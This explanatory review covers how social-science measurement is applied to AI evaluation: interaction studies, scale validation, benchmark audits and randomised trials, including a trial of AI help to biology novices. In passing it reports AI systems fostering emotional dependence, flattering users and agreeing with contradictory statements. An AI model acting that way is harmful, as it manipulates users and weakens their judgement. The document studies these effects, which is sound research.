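# Measuring how people and AI systems affect each other: social-science methods in AI evaluation

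## What an interaction evaluation measures

An interaction evaluation tests what happens over an exchange between a person, real or simulated, and an AI system. The usual way to evaluate a language model is to give it prompts and grade its answers, which leaves the person out. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a college student who talks to an AI companion every day for several months. Over that time, the conversations start to shape the student's decisions and the student comes to depend on the system emotionally, even though each reply would pass a standard safety test on its own.

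The student is hypothetical, but slow drift of this kind does happen. *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here’s what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026) describes "Vera", a 44-year-old woman from Massachusetts who began using AI in 2023 for small jobs such as working out the calories in her dogs' food. In November 2025, she and a customised version of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, declared their love for each other. "I didn't go in to set up an AI companion," Vera told Tait. Only a record that covers both the early small jobs and the declaration of love, some two years apart, would show the change. One case is not enough to establish whether such a relationship does harm or good.

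A static test scores a model's answers to fixed prompts, with no continuing exchange. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules that anyone can rerun on any model, so scores are comparable. Most safety benchmarks are fairly narrow static tests. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% covered only risks that the designers had named in advance, such as toxic language or a fixed list of prompts for getting round a model's safeguards. About 79% reduced safety to a pass rate. They point out that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) adds that AI companies often present such scores as signs of safety progress when they release a model, although the scores tend to rise with general capability anyway.

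Ibrahim and colleagues count a study with human participants as static if the participants see only single replies. They would count a fully automated conversation with a simulated user (a language model playing the human side) as interactive if the evaluation follows how the exchange develops and researchers have checked the findings against effects on real people. Much of the argument over simulated users is about whether anyone has met both conditions.

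### Why static tests miss gradual harm

Ibrahim and colleagues object that static tests examine one turn at a time, assume one universal user, and measure a model's output instead of its effect. Their critique first appeared in May 2024 as *Beyond Static AI Evaluations*, which proposed the name "human interaction evaluations", and they published a revised version in October 2025.

One argument for studying interactions over time is that small effects add up. One slightly biased answer about a job candidate may do little, but the same bias over many conversations can shape how a manager hires. Warm replies that are harmless individually can encourage attachment over months. Some behaviour also appears late. In multi-turn tests, models sometimes expressed humanlike desires only after the conversation had gone on for a while. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026)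 gives the example of a user who mentions mental health troubles ten times. Within one conversation, this may reflect curiosity about the subject, but over ten weekly sessions it may be a sign of rising risk, even though the amount of text is much the same.

There is experimental evidence that elapsed time matters. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had about 2,000 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered one model's internal activity to make versions that were more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning that they joked, claimed feelings and showed interest in a friendship to differing degrees. After a month, people who had talked to the more relationship-seeking versions scored about 6 points higher, on a 100-point scale,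 for interest in seeking AI companionship in future than people who had talked to the less relationship-seeking ones. In a parallel study where participants had only one conversation, the researchers detected no such difference a month later. So even a test with real people would have missed the effect if it had stopped after one session.

Researchers and paid crowdworkers write most test prompts, and using their prompts to represent everyone's assumes a universal user. Actual users differ in expertise, dialect and state of mind, and models respond differently as a result. Ibrahim and colleagues cite experiments in which models refused dangerous requests more or less often depending on who the user seemed to be, and others in which replies were more toxic towards African American English than towards Standard American English. An average over one set of prompts can hide that a model behaves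 considerably worse for one group of people.

A test by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, illustrates the difference between output and effect. An addendum to the system card for its GPT-5 model (a system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests) includes an evaluation called "Emotional Reliance". A model judge, which is a language model that grades text against written criteria, checks whether any outputs break OpenAI's policies on unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. This is worth doing, since a model that openly invites dependence ought to fail. But the test doesn't measure whether anybody became dependent, because grading outputs yields no data about people. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise note that a grader can correctly label a sentence manipulative without learning whether it changed anyone's decision.

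This objection seems the hardest to answer with static tests alone. Developers can use longer scripts to address the complaint about single turns and more varied prompts to address the complaint about the universal user, but neither change adds a person's later choices to the data. Ibrahim and colleagues still consider static tests useful for toxic or illegal content, where the evaluator only needs to classify the content. They also suggest that once an experiment with people has linked a pattern in a model's replies to an effect, researchers can screen for that pattern with an inexpensive static test. The validity of that test would depend on the quality of the experiment.

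### What to measure, and where the evidence comes from

Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring three things. The first is psychological effects, which are changes in what people believe or feel. These can be measured with tools such as the Decision Regret Scale, a questionnaire that psychologists have tested on groups of people to check that it measures how much someone regrets a choice. The second is behaviour, both during use, such as how many questions people ask the model, and afterwards, such as whether they donate to a cause because the AI recommended it. The third is the quality of what the person and the AI produce together, such as how consistent a jointly written summary is with the document it summarises.

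A system can improve one of these outcomes while worsening another. The student with the AI companion might write better essays and feel content, but have stopped asking friends for advice. An evaluator who looked only at the essays would approve of the system, but might not after counting the student's conversations with friends. For this reason, Ibrahim and colleagues want evaluators to state before they start which property of the model they suspect leads to which behaviour, and which behaviour leads to which change in the user. Evaluators can then use this causal path to decide what to vary and what to record.

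The record can be a self-report, based on what participants say about themselves or the AI, or a behavioural measure, based on what they do. Ibrahim and colleagues describe three sources of evidence for either kind of record.

Researchers have the most control in studies with live participants, because they decide what the model does and can hand out questionnaires before and after. However, the setting is artificial and the studies are expensive.

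Chat logs record real use on a large enough scale to reveal rare events. In a study reported by The Decoder, Anthropic's researchers found emotional attachment to Claude in about 1 in 1,200 interactions and reliance or dependency in about 1 in 2,500. A laboratory study with a few hundred conversations might well contain neither. Logs are much less useful for identifying causes. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user became more frequent between late 2024 and late 2025, but Anthropic could not say whether this reflected a change in the users, in the feedback they gave, or in their willingness to raise vulnerable subjects. Companies hold most of the logs, and privacy is an obstacle to sharing them.

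Simulated users let researchers test situations that would be wrong to try on people. *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (2026), for example, simulates prolonged use of AI companions, including by children, and scores the conversations on 24 dimensions of developmental risk. Short tests overestimated long-term safety, and for some users who seemed safer, the risks became visible only late in the simulation. These results are a reason to run longer tests, but they are weaker evidence about children, because the simulation produces only conversations, and any effect on a real child has to be inferred from them.

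### The terms for judging a measurement

A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot makes people dependent on it cannot observe dependence directly, because it is a construct, an abstract quality. The researcher has to measure something observable instead. Kirk and colleagues used several such measures for the related idea of attachment. Every week they asked participants how sad they felt when the conversations ended, which they called separation distress. At the end of the study, they also let participants choose whether to spend some of their own time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did.

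Reliability is how closely repeated or parallel measurements agree. If the same person scored 70 on the question about sadness on Monday and 20 on Tuesday, though nothing had changed in between, the question would be unreliable and there would be little point in asking what the scores meant.

Construct validity is how far a measure captures the construct it is named after. It is hard to establish for goodbyes, because people say "please" and "thank you" to machines and a goodbye may be no more than manners. Kirk and colleagues found two results that manners alone would not obviously produce. Participants who said goodbye also reported much more separation distress (65.6 against 35.9 on a 100-point scale), and the odds of a goodbye were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after one conversation. But people can be sorry to leave without being dependent. *Psychologists challenge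 a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. The bonds could matter a great deal to the people who had them, but the reviewers concluded that the studies did not show either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. A questionnaire with "addiction" in its title may therefore be measuring something milder.

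Internal validity is the degree to which researchers can attribute a difference between groups to the treatment. If heavy chatbot users are lonelier than other people, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or lonely people may use chatbots more. A randomised trial addresses this problem by assigning people to conditions at random, so that on average the groups differ only in the treatment. Kirk and colleagues randomised the warmth of the model, so the effect of warmth is a causal finding. They did not randomise who had a month of conversations and who had a single conversation, and they say that the doubled odds of a goodbye do not support a causal claim.

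A control group consists of the participants who do not receive the AI access under test. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial in which about 1,400 American adults either discussed personal dilemmas with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or were in a control group with no AI. What such a trial measures depends on which groups are compared. People with the flattering AI reported slightly lower satisfaction with their real-world social contacts than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). This comparison measures the effect of flattery, while finding out whether it is better to have an AI adviser or none requires a comparison with the control group.

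External validity is how far a result holds for other people, tasks, settings and models. The participants in the study by Kirk and colleagues were British adults who had short daily chats for a month with a model much smaller than the leading systems. A teenager who talks to a newer model for hours every night is in a very different situation, and we can't tell from the trial whether the effects would be larger, smaller or different in kind.

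### Where the idea came from

Researchers in human-computer interaction have long studied how people use machines, including machines that nobody has built yet. In their "Wizard of Oz" technique, a hidden person plays the part of the computer. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell proposed a version in which people would openly stand in for future AI systems. Their main example was a debate between two such systems with a human judge, and they wanted to know whether people judge well enough for AI developers to train on their verdicts. They did not examine how months of use might change the judge. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), Lee, Srivastava and colleagues brought people into the testing of language models with HALIE, a framework that scores the process of working with a model and the user's experience as well as the finished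 output. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues then turned to harms that build up over time, and by 2026 Mitchell and colleagues were calling on the whole field of natural language processing to make long-term change in users its new mission.

### Which method should decide

Researchers largely agree that the interaction needs to be measured, but they disagree about which method should decide whether a model is good or safe for its users. Mitchell and colleagues compare the methods and find that each has limitations. Trials isolate causes, but they usually last only weeks, and participants know their conversations are being logged. Field studies follow people in ordinary use but cannot establish cause and effect. Simulations are cheap and put nobody at risk, but they become less realistic the longer they run.

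The advice to combine methods is sensible but does not help much when their results conflict. For example, simulated users might grow dependent on a new model, while a four-week trial finds no change in anyone's wellbeing and more and more people in the chat logs call the model their closest friend. The developer still has to decide whether to release the model. Some researchers would rely on the trial, because only the trial isolates a cause. Others would put more trust in the logs, because four weeks is a short time in a friendship, or in the simulation, because it can reveal risks before the public uses the model. Still others would want to know how well people and the model perform together before calling it good for anyone. Some would accept none of these results until the people running the tests had defined dependence.

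## The case for defining and validating the concept first

Some researchers hold that a test score means little until the test's makers have defined the concept they want to measure and shown that the test captures it. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) make this case in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*. They point out that social scientists have spent more than fifty years measuring concepts such as democracy and media bias, which nobody can observe directly and which people define in different ways. A chatbot's tendency to stereotype and its users' dependence on it share both difficulties.

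No later step can make up for a missing definition. A larger trial only estimates the same number more precisely, which doesn't help if that number doesn't measure dependence. Without a definition, two teams with opposite results can't tell whether they disagree about the model or about what "dependence" means. Wallach and colleagues cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping. Both give only a high-level definition of a stereotype, so crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether, say, a true generalisation about a group counts as one.

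### Four levels, with overreliance as the example

Wallach and colleagues divide measurement into four levels, adapted from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. The background concept is everything people mean by a word. The systematised concept is one explicit definition, which specifies what an observer would have to see. The measurement instrument is whatever produces the numbers, such as a questionnaire or a scoring rule, and the measurements are those numbers.

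The background concept of overreliance on an AI adviser covers both a doctor who follows an AI's wrong diagnosis and a person who no longer decides anything without asking a chatbot. Either problem can occur without the other. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) separate them in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, using "overreliance" for single failures of judgement, such as accepting a wrong output, and "overdependence" for a lasting habit of letting the AI replace one's own judgement.

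Suppose a researcher chooses to study single failures and has people answer yes-or-no medical questions with an AI's help. Overreliance still has at least two reasonable definitions. On the broad definition, a person overrelies whenever the AI is wrong and the person's final answer matches it. On the narrow definition, a person overrelies only if they switch from the right answer to the AI's wrong one. The narrow definition leaves out people who were already wrong, since their agreement with the AI may be a coincidence.

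These definitions need different instruments. For the broad one, the researcher can show the question and the advice together and record a single answer. For the narrow one, the researcher must also record what each person thought before seeing the advice. The two measurements can rank models in opposite orders. In the invented figures below, each model gave wrong advice in 100 cases.

| | Model A | Model B |
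|---|---|---|
| Person was already wrong and stayed wrong | 70 | 20 |
| Person was right and switched to the AI's wrong answer | 6 | 40 |
| Person was right and kept the right answer | 24 | 40 |
| Overreliance, broad definition | 76 of 100 (76%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Overreliance, narrow definition | 6 of 30 (20%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |

Model A tends to fail on hard questions, where most people were wrong anyway. Model B fails on easier ones and leads people to abandon correct answers. A developer who wanted less overreliance would choose Model B under the broad definition and Model A under the narrow one.

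Experimenters are divided in this way. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, of which ten used the broad definition and ten the narrow one. The other two sorted outcomes by whether the AI's influence had helped or hurt. A study that recorded only final answers can't be rescored later under the narrow definition.

Neither definition fits ordinary conversation well. As Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues point out, a user may accept a chatbot's argument but reject its recommendation, and the chatbot's influence may build up over many turns with no clear moment of decision. A researcher interested in conversations would have to start again from the definition.

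Wallach and colleagues also see a practical benefit in writing the definition down separately. Most doctors and patients can't analyze a scoring program, but they can say whether it is worse for an AI to leave a person's false belief uncorrected or to persuade someone of a new one.

### Checking that the levels match

Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of validity that researchers should check before they use the numbers. A definition and an instrument have face validity if they look reasonable, which anyone can judge. They have content validity if they cover the important parts of the concept and nothing else. For instance, a specialist might object that yes-or-no questions leave out users who hand over a whole task.

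Convergent validity means the scores agree with those from an established measure of the same or a similar concept. Discriminant validity means they don't agree too closely with measures of other concepts. The broad definition of overreliance seems to have weak discriminant validity. Of Model A's 76 cases, 70 involved people who already had the wrong answer, so a test of medical knowledge might rank the participants in much the same order.

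Researchers check hypothesis validity by testing whether the scores reproduce known findings, such as that people who enjoy effortful thinking less tend to overrely more. Predictive validity is the extent to which the scores predict events outside the test, such as who later follows bad advice at home. Consequential validity concerns the effects of acting on the scores. For example, a developer might reduce overreliance by making the model hedge everything, and users might then ignore its good advice too.

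Comparing scores with human labels is a much narrower check than validating the concept. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* that experts agreed with the benchmark's automatic grader in 83.3% of the cases reviewed, but the experts and the grader could agree while both using a poor definition.

Validation has no fixed threshold for success, and Wallach and colleagues concede that deciding what counts as "sufficiently valid" is one of the trickiest parts. They want stronger evidence when the stakes are higher, and new checks whenever someone uses an instrument in a new context.

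### How psychologists build a scale

If the researcher decides that overdependence is the real concern, one session of medical questions won't reveal it, and a questionnaire is a more natural instrument. One example is the LLM-D12, in which people rate 12 items on a six-point scale. Six items cover instrumental dependency, which is relying on the model to get things done, and six cover relationship dependency, which is relying on it for company.

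Psychologists usually begin by writing more items than they need, then drop the ones that specialists or trial respondents find unclear or irrelevant. They give the rest to a large sample. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model Dependency Scale* (2026) cites a rule of thumb of at least ten participants per item, or 120 for the 12-item LLM-D12, and recommends more.

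The next step is factor analysis, a method for finding groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. Psychologists treat each group as the sign of one underlying quality, called a factor. In an exploratory analysis they let the groups emerge from the data, and in a confirmatory analysis they state the groups in advance and test how well the data fit. The model for each item is:

x = τ + λf + ε

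Here x is a person's answer and f is the person's level on the factor. The loading, λ, is how strongly the answer depends on the factor. The intercept, τ, is the expected answer when f is zero, and ε is noise. An item with a loading near zero barely reflects the factor, so it is a candidate for removal. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (2026) reports a confirmatory analysis that supported the original two groups of items in Spanish.

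Psychologists also want the items within a group to agree with one another, which they call internal consistency. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

In this formula, k is the number of items. If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total score equals the sum of the item variances and alpha is zero. The more the items move together, the larger the variance of the total and the closer alpha comes to 1. The Turkish paper reports alphas of 0.84 for the instrumental items and 0.91 for the relationship items. If all the items have equal variance, those values correspond to average correlations between items of about 0.47 and 0.63. But a scale that asked the same question six times in slightly different words would also have a high alpha, and it would cover very little of the concept.

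Alpha is also calculated from a single sitting, so it can't show whether scores are stable over time. To check that, researchers give the same people the scale again after an interval in which they expect no real change. This is especially important for studies of gradual harm. If people's scores drift by five points on their own, a five-point rise after a month with a chatbot is weak evidence that the chatbot had an effect.

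To gather convergent and discriminant evidence, the Spanish researchers compared the LLM-D12 with other measures. Both kinds of dependency were related to those measures in the directions that earlier research on technology dependence predicted. The results also suggested that the scale reflects acceptance of AI rather than general anxiety about it. This is reasonable support for the scale, but it doesn't establish that high scorers would struggle if they lost access to the model.

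A scale has measurement invariance if it works the same way across groups. If Turkish users scored higher on the LLM-D12 than Spanish users, they might be more dependent, or an item might sound milder in Turkish. Researchers test for invariance by fitting the factor model in both groups and comparing the results. If the loadings match, the scale has metric invariance, which means a given difference in dependency changes the answers by the same amount in both languages. The intercepts must also match before researchers can compare the groups' average scores. Recovering the two original factors in Spanish is a good start, but it isn't enough for that comparison. The same problem can arise within one language, since users of a companion app and users of a coding assistant may interpret "I rely on it" differently.

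### Item response theory

A simple total gives every item the same weight. Item response theory instead models the probability of each answer from the properties of both the person and the item. In the common two-parameter version, the probability of a correct answer is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, which is how sharply it separates people above that difficulty from people below it. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. When a is 1, a person one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time and a person one unit below it 27% of the time. When a is 2, the chances are 88% and 12%, so the item distinguishes these two people much better.

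In a test of overreliance, each item could be a piece of wrong advice, with θ as a person's ability to resist bad advice and b as how tempting the advice is. A researcher could then estimate how misleading a model's errors are separately from how gullible its test group was. The researcher could also compare two models tested on different groups, as long as both groups saw some of the same items.

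A single ability score, θ, works only if one ability lies behind all the items. If resisting bad medical advice and resisting bad legal advice are separate skills, θ combines them, and the researcher still has to define the concept being measured.

### What audits of existing benchmarks found

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences. Twenty-nine experts recorded how each paper defined its subject, chose its tasks and supported its claims. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, even though using realistic tasks could count as evidence. Few papers (16.0%) used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

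They consider GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school maths problems, generally valid for testing grade-school maths. They are less comfortable when people treat a high score as evidence of logical reasoning in general, a far broader concept than the problems cover.

The percentages are not exact to the decimal place. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out tests that companies publish without peer review.

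A benchmark can lack evidence of validity and still be valid. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), several of whom are Wallach's co-authors, looked for direct evidence in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Two benchmarks that both measure bias should rank the models in a similar order. For safety concepts such as bias and refusal, the rankings often agreed only weakly, and some pairs of benchmarks were negatively correlated.

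The most awkward result was that BBQ's rankings of models followed those of reasoning benchmarks more closely than those of other bias benchmarks. BBQ's accuracy score is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the passage. A model that picks John may be biased or may just reason badly.

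Benchmarks scored by a model judge tended to produce similar rankings, whatever they were meant to measure. Once the researchers accounted for this, sharing a concept no longer predicted that two benchmarks would agree.

The data did support some distinctions. Desai and colleagues used a simple form of item response theory to test whether one underlying ability could predict a model's answers on two benchmarks, or whether each benchmark needed its own. Separate abilities improved predictions most for refusal (turning down harmful requests) and over-refusal (turning down harmless ones). Designers had created over-refusal tests because refusal tests couldn't detect overly cautious models, so here a clearer concept seems to have produced a better measurement.

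Desai and colleagues do not call the weakly correlated safety tests bad, since bias may be several different things. They also excluded multi-turn benchmarks, so their results apply only to static tests, and interaction evaluations could do better or worse.

### Unsuitable scales and slow validation

One objection is that scales designed for people may not suit models. *GYROval* (2026) describes a study in which Meyer and colleagues gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 models. Such questionnaires often include reversed items, so that someone who agrees with "I stay calm" should disagree with "I worry a lot". Among people, scores on ordinary and reversed items correlated between −0.69 and −0.82. Among models, the correlations were between +0.61 and +0.81, because a model that agreed with one statement also tended to agree with its opposite. Response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the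 variance in the models' answers, compared with 9% to 16% in people's.

A test can be internally consistent without measuring the factors it was designed to measure. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier test of a standard personality inventory on three models, in which the expected factors did not appear even where alpha, a measure of internal consistency, was acceptable. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) concludes that researchers should develop tests specifically for AI. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) instead looks for whatever dimensions distinguish one model's answers from another's.

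This is a strong objection to personality tests for chatbots. It also casts doubt on having a simulated user fill in the LLM-D12 and calling the result dependence. But it is a weak objection to scales that people fill in about themselves, which most interaction evaluations would need. Wallach and colleagues warn against naively transferring human tests to AI. They want to borrow the habit of checking. Checks of this kind, such as factor analysis and reversed items, exposed the problems with human scales.

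The other common objection is that validation is too slow. By the time psychologists have tested, revised and retested a scale, the developer may have replaced the model. Wallach and colleagues agree that adopting their framework would take a lot of work, and add that any improvement on current practice would too. That is fair, but it doesn't help a developer who has to decide about a release next month.

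The objection seems weaker for measures of people than for tests of models. People answer the LLM-D12 about their main language model, whichever that is, so psychologists needn't rewrite it for every release. Even for tests of models, Desai and colleagues found that their results held for models released before and after October 2024. The objection is stronger when models can learn the test. Bean and colleagues think GSM8K scores have probably risen over time partly because the problems leaked into training data.

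Defining a concept will not settle every disagreement about it. A user may regard nightly conversations with a companion as friendship while a clinician regards them as dependence. Writing down both definitions shows what they disagree about, but Wallach and colleagues offer no rule for choosing between the definitions. Researchers who measure only what someone has already defined may also miss other risks. Most of the safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed covered only risks named in advance, and better definitions of those risks would not reveal the others.

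### A psychometrics for machines

In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), of the Toronto company Evolutionairy AI, try to deal with both the unsuitable scales and the pace of change. They propose keeping psychologists' methods but building new measures for AI systems. These would produce a "Machine Mindprint", a profile of a system's behaviour on eight dimensions, including calibration (how well the system's confidence matches its accuracy) and suggestibility resistance (how well it holds on to a correct answer under pressure).

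To test suggestibility, an evaluator would ask a factual question, then have the user disagree, claim authority or keep insisting. The evaluator would record when and how the answer changed. Evaluators would keep varying the wording so that models could not memorise the test. Each profile would list the model version, its tools, the margins of error and an expiry date, and evaluators would repeat the tests after updates. This is a sensible response to the speed at which models change, because results that are valid for one version may not be valid for the next.

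All of this is still a proposal. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin tested no models and present no data, so no reliability figures or factor analysis support the eight dimensions. They cite earlier work on several of the parts, including tests of sycophancy (the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth), but nobody has shown that the parts fit together into one profile. Desai and colleagues found weak agreement among safety benchmarks, which is a reason to doubt that the parts will fit together, at least without substantial revision. One of the eight dimensions, drift monitoring, is defined as the stability of the other seven, so it is hardly a separate trait.

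A Mindprint would also contain no measurements of people. Even its "expressive alignment" dimension, which covers whether a system's warmth suits the situation without misleading the user, would measure only the system's output, as OpenAI's test of emotional reliance does.

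## The case for randomised trials with people

A validated scale could show that heavy users of a chatbot are more dependent on it than light users, but not that the chatbot made them so. Supporters of randomised trials consider this gap the most serious. A head teacher who is thinking of giving pupils a chatbot tutor wants to know what the tutor would change, and comparing pupils who already use one with pupils who don't wouldn't establish that.

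*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) traces the logic of randomised trials to the potential outcomes framework, which defines causal effects and sets out the assumptions needed to estimate them.

### One person, two outcomes

Suppose a pupil called Ana is about to take a maths test. Let Y(1) be the score she would get after revising with a chatbot, and Y(0) the score she would get after revising without it. The effect of the chatbot on Ana is Y(1) − Y(0). If the scores are 70 and 62, the effect is 8 points. But Ana revises one way and takes the test once, so nobody sees both scores. If she revised with the chatbot, having her revise without it and retake the test a week later wouldn't recover the missing score, because she would already have taken the test once and learned from the chatbot.

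Averages are easier to estimate. The average treatment effect is:

ATE = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

Here E is the average over everyone in the population. If a coin toss decides which pupils get the chatbot, those who get it are a random sample of all the pupils, so their average score estimates E[Y(1)]. In the same way, the average score of the others estimates E[Y(0)]. The difference between the two averages estimates the average treatment effect, and the estimate becomes more precise as the groups grow.

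If pupils choose for themselves, the same subtraction gives something else:

difference between users and non-users = effect on users + (users' average Y(0) − non-users' average Y(0))

The part in brackets is selection bias, the difference that would exist even if nobody had a chatbot. Suppose the pupils who choose to use the chatbot are struggling and would average 60 without it, while the other pupils average 70. If the chatbot adds 5 points, its users average 65. A researcher who compared the two groups would conclude that the chatbot lowers scores by 5 points, and data on a million more pupils would only make this wrong estimate more precise. The researcher could adjust for last year's marks, but not for differences that nobody recorded. Random assignment balances recorded and unrecorded differences on average.

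Studies without random assignment can sometimes show causes. If a district gives some schools a tutor a year before others for administrative reasons, comparing the schools may come close to an experiment. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counts these "quasi-experiments" as causal evidence alongside randomised trials. Even so, the review had only 52 causal papers on generative AI in education by November 2026, up from 20 in March. A researcher with a quasi-experiment has to argue that the two groups of schools would have done equally well without the tutor, whereas random assignment makes this true on average.

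The average treatment effect can hide opposite effects on different people. If a chatbot raises half the pupils' scores by 10 points and lowers the other half's by 10, the average effect is zero. The framework assumes that everyone in the treatment group gets the same treatment and that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else's outcome. The 16 practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed said that both assumptions are harder to meet when models change and people in control groups find their own AI.

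### A trial from start to finish

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a completed trial that illustrates each step. The trial studied whether AI helps beginners do practical laboratory work.

They began with the population, the group of people the result is supposed to describe. They recruited 153 adults in the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so "novice" here means someone new to lab work, who may still know some biology.

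Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five laboratory tasks. Hong and colleagues gave them goals but no methods, so participants had to work out what to do as well as do it, which gave the AI something to help with.

The trial had two arms, or groups. One could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The control arm could use the internet, but the researchers blocked AI tools. Without internet access for the control arm, anything a search engine could have supplied would have counted as an effect of the AI. Everyone took the same four-hour course on using language models before the assignment, so the arms did not differ in training.

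Hong and colleagues chose one main outcome measure, whether a person completed all three tasks in a core sequence. Naming one main outcome guards against false positives. A researcher who tests 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual threshold of 0.05 has a 64% chance of at least one "significant" result even if the treatment does nothing.

Preregistration is a dated public record of such choices. Hong and colleagues registered the trial before participants started, and registered the detailed analysis plan later, before any of the analysts knew who was in which arm. They changed some details afterwards. For example, they lowered the threshold for success on one task after the trial had ended, but before the analysts learned the assignments. Researchers can still change a preregistered plan, but readers can see the changes and judge the reasons for them.

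An independent statistician then assigned people to the arms, using a public source of random numbers so that outsiders could check for tampering. The statistician randomised the morning and afternoon sessions separately, which is called stratified assignment. The aim here was to share out laboratory space, but researchers often stratify by experience or skill so that chance doesn't put most of the experts in one arm. The arm with AI had 77 people and the arm without it had 76.

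Blinded scoring means that the people who judge the results don't know which arm they came from. Two coordinators collected the participants' samples under code names and mixed the arms together before passing them on. No trial of this kind can hide from participants whether they have AI, so those with it may try harder and those without it may get discouraged. The risk is greater in small in-house studies. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a randomised study in which people reproduced the results of 20 scientific papers with and without AI agents. All five participants were also co-authors. They presumably knew what result the study might show, and the paper acknowledges that this could have influenced them.

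In their main analysis, Hong and colleagues counted everyone in the arm the statistician had assigned them to, which is called intention-to-treat analysis. They counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures. Excluding these people could have biased the comparison, because people don't drop out at random. On one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the AI arm and 55.3% of the control arm succeeded, with a p-value of 0.059. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference. Among the 128 people with good attendance, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the p-value fell to 0.025. The lower p-value is not necessarily stronger evidence, because attendance as well as random assignment determined who was in these groups.

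### What the biology trial found

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The trial provided no evidence that AI helped people finish (p = 0.759), but it also provided little evidence that AI made no difference. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

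The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without, and calculated that 75 people per arm would give a 90% chance of detecting that difference. A group of experts and forecasters was also too optimistic, predicting 27.0% and 12.0%. Because so few people in the control arm succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

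Hong and colleagues then combined the data from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the range that has a 95% probability of containing the effect, given the model) from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that AI helped at all was 85.5%. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. These results suggest a modest benefit, but the researchers decided to combine the data only after seeing the low completion rates. The lead at 21 steps is also weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who reaches a late step of a task has already passed the earlier ones.

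AI has made a much larger difference to biology tasks that people do at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices' accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with AI. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with AI (interval 2.63 to 6.87). *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, calls the overall evidence mixed and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. That seems plausible, but nobody randomly assigned people to one kind of task or the other, and the studies also differed in other ways.

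### How many people a trial needs

Researchers can estimate the necessary size of a trial in advance. For an outcome such as a test score, with two equal arms, the usual approximation is:

n per arm = 2(z_{α/2} + z_β)² / d²

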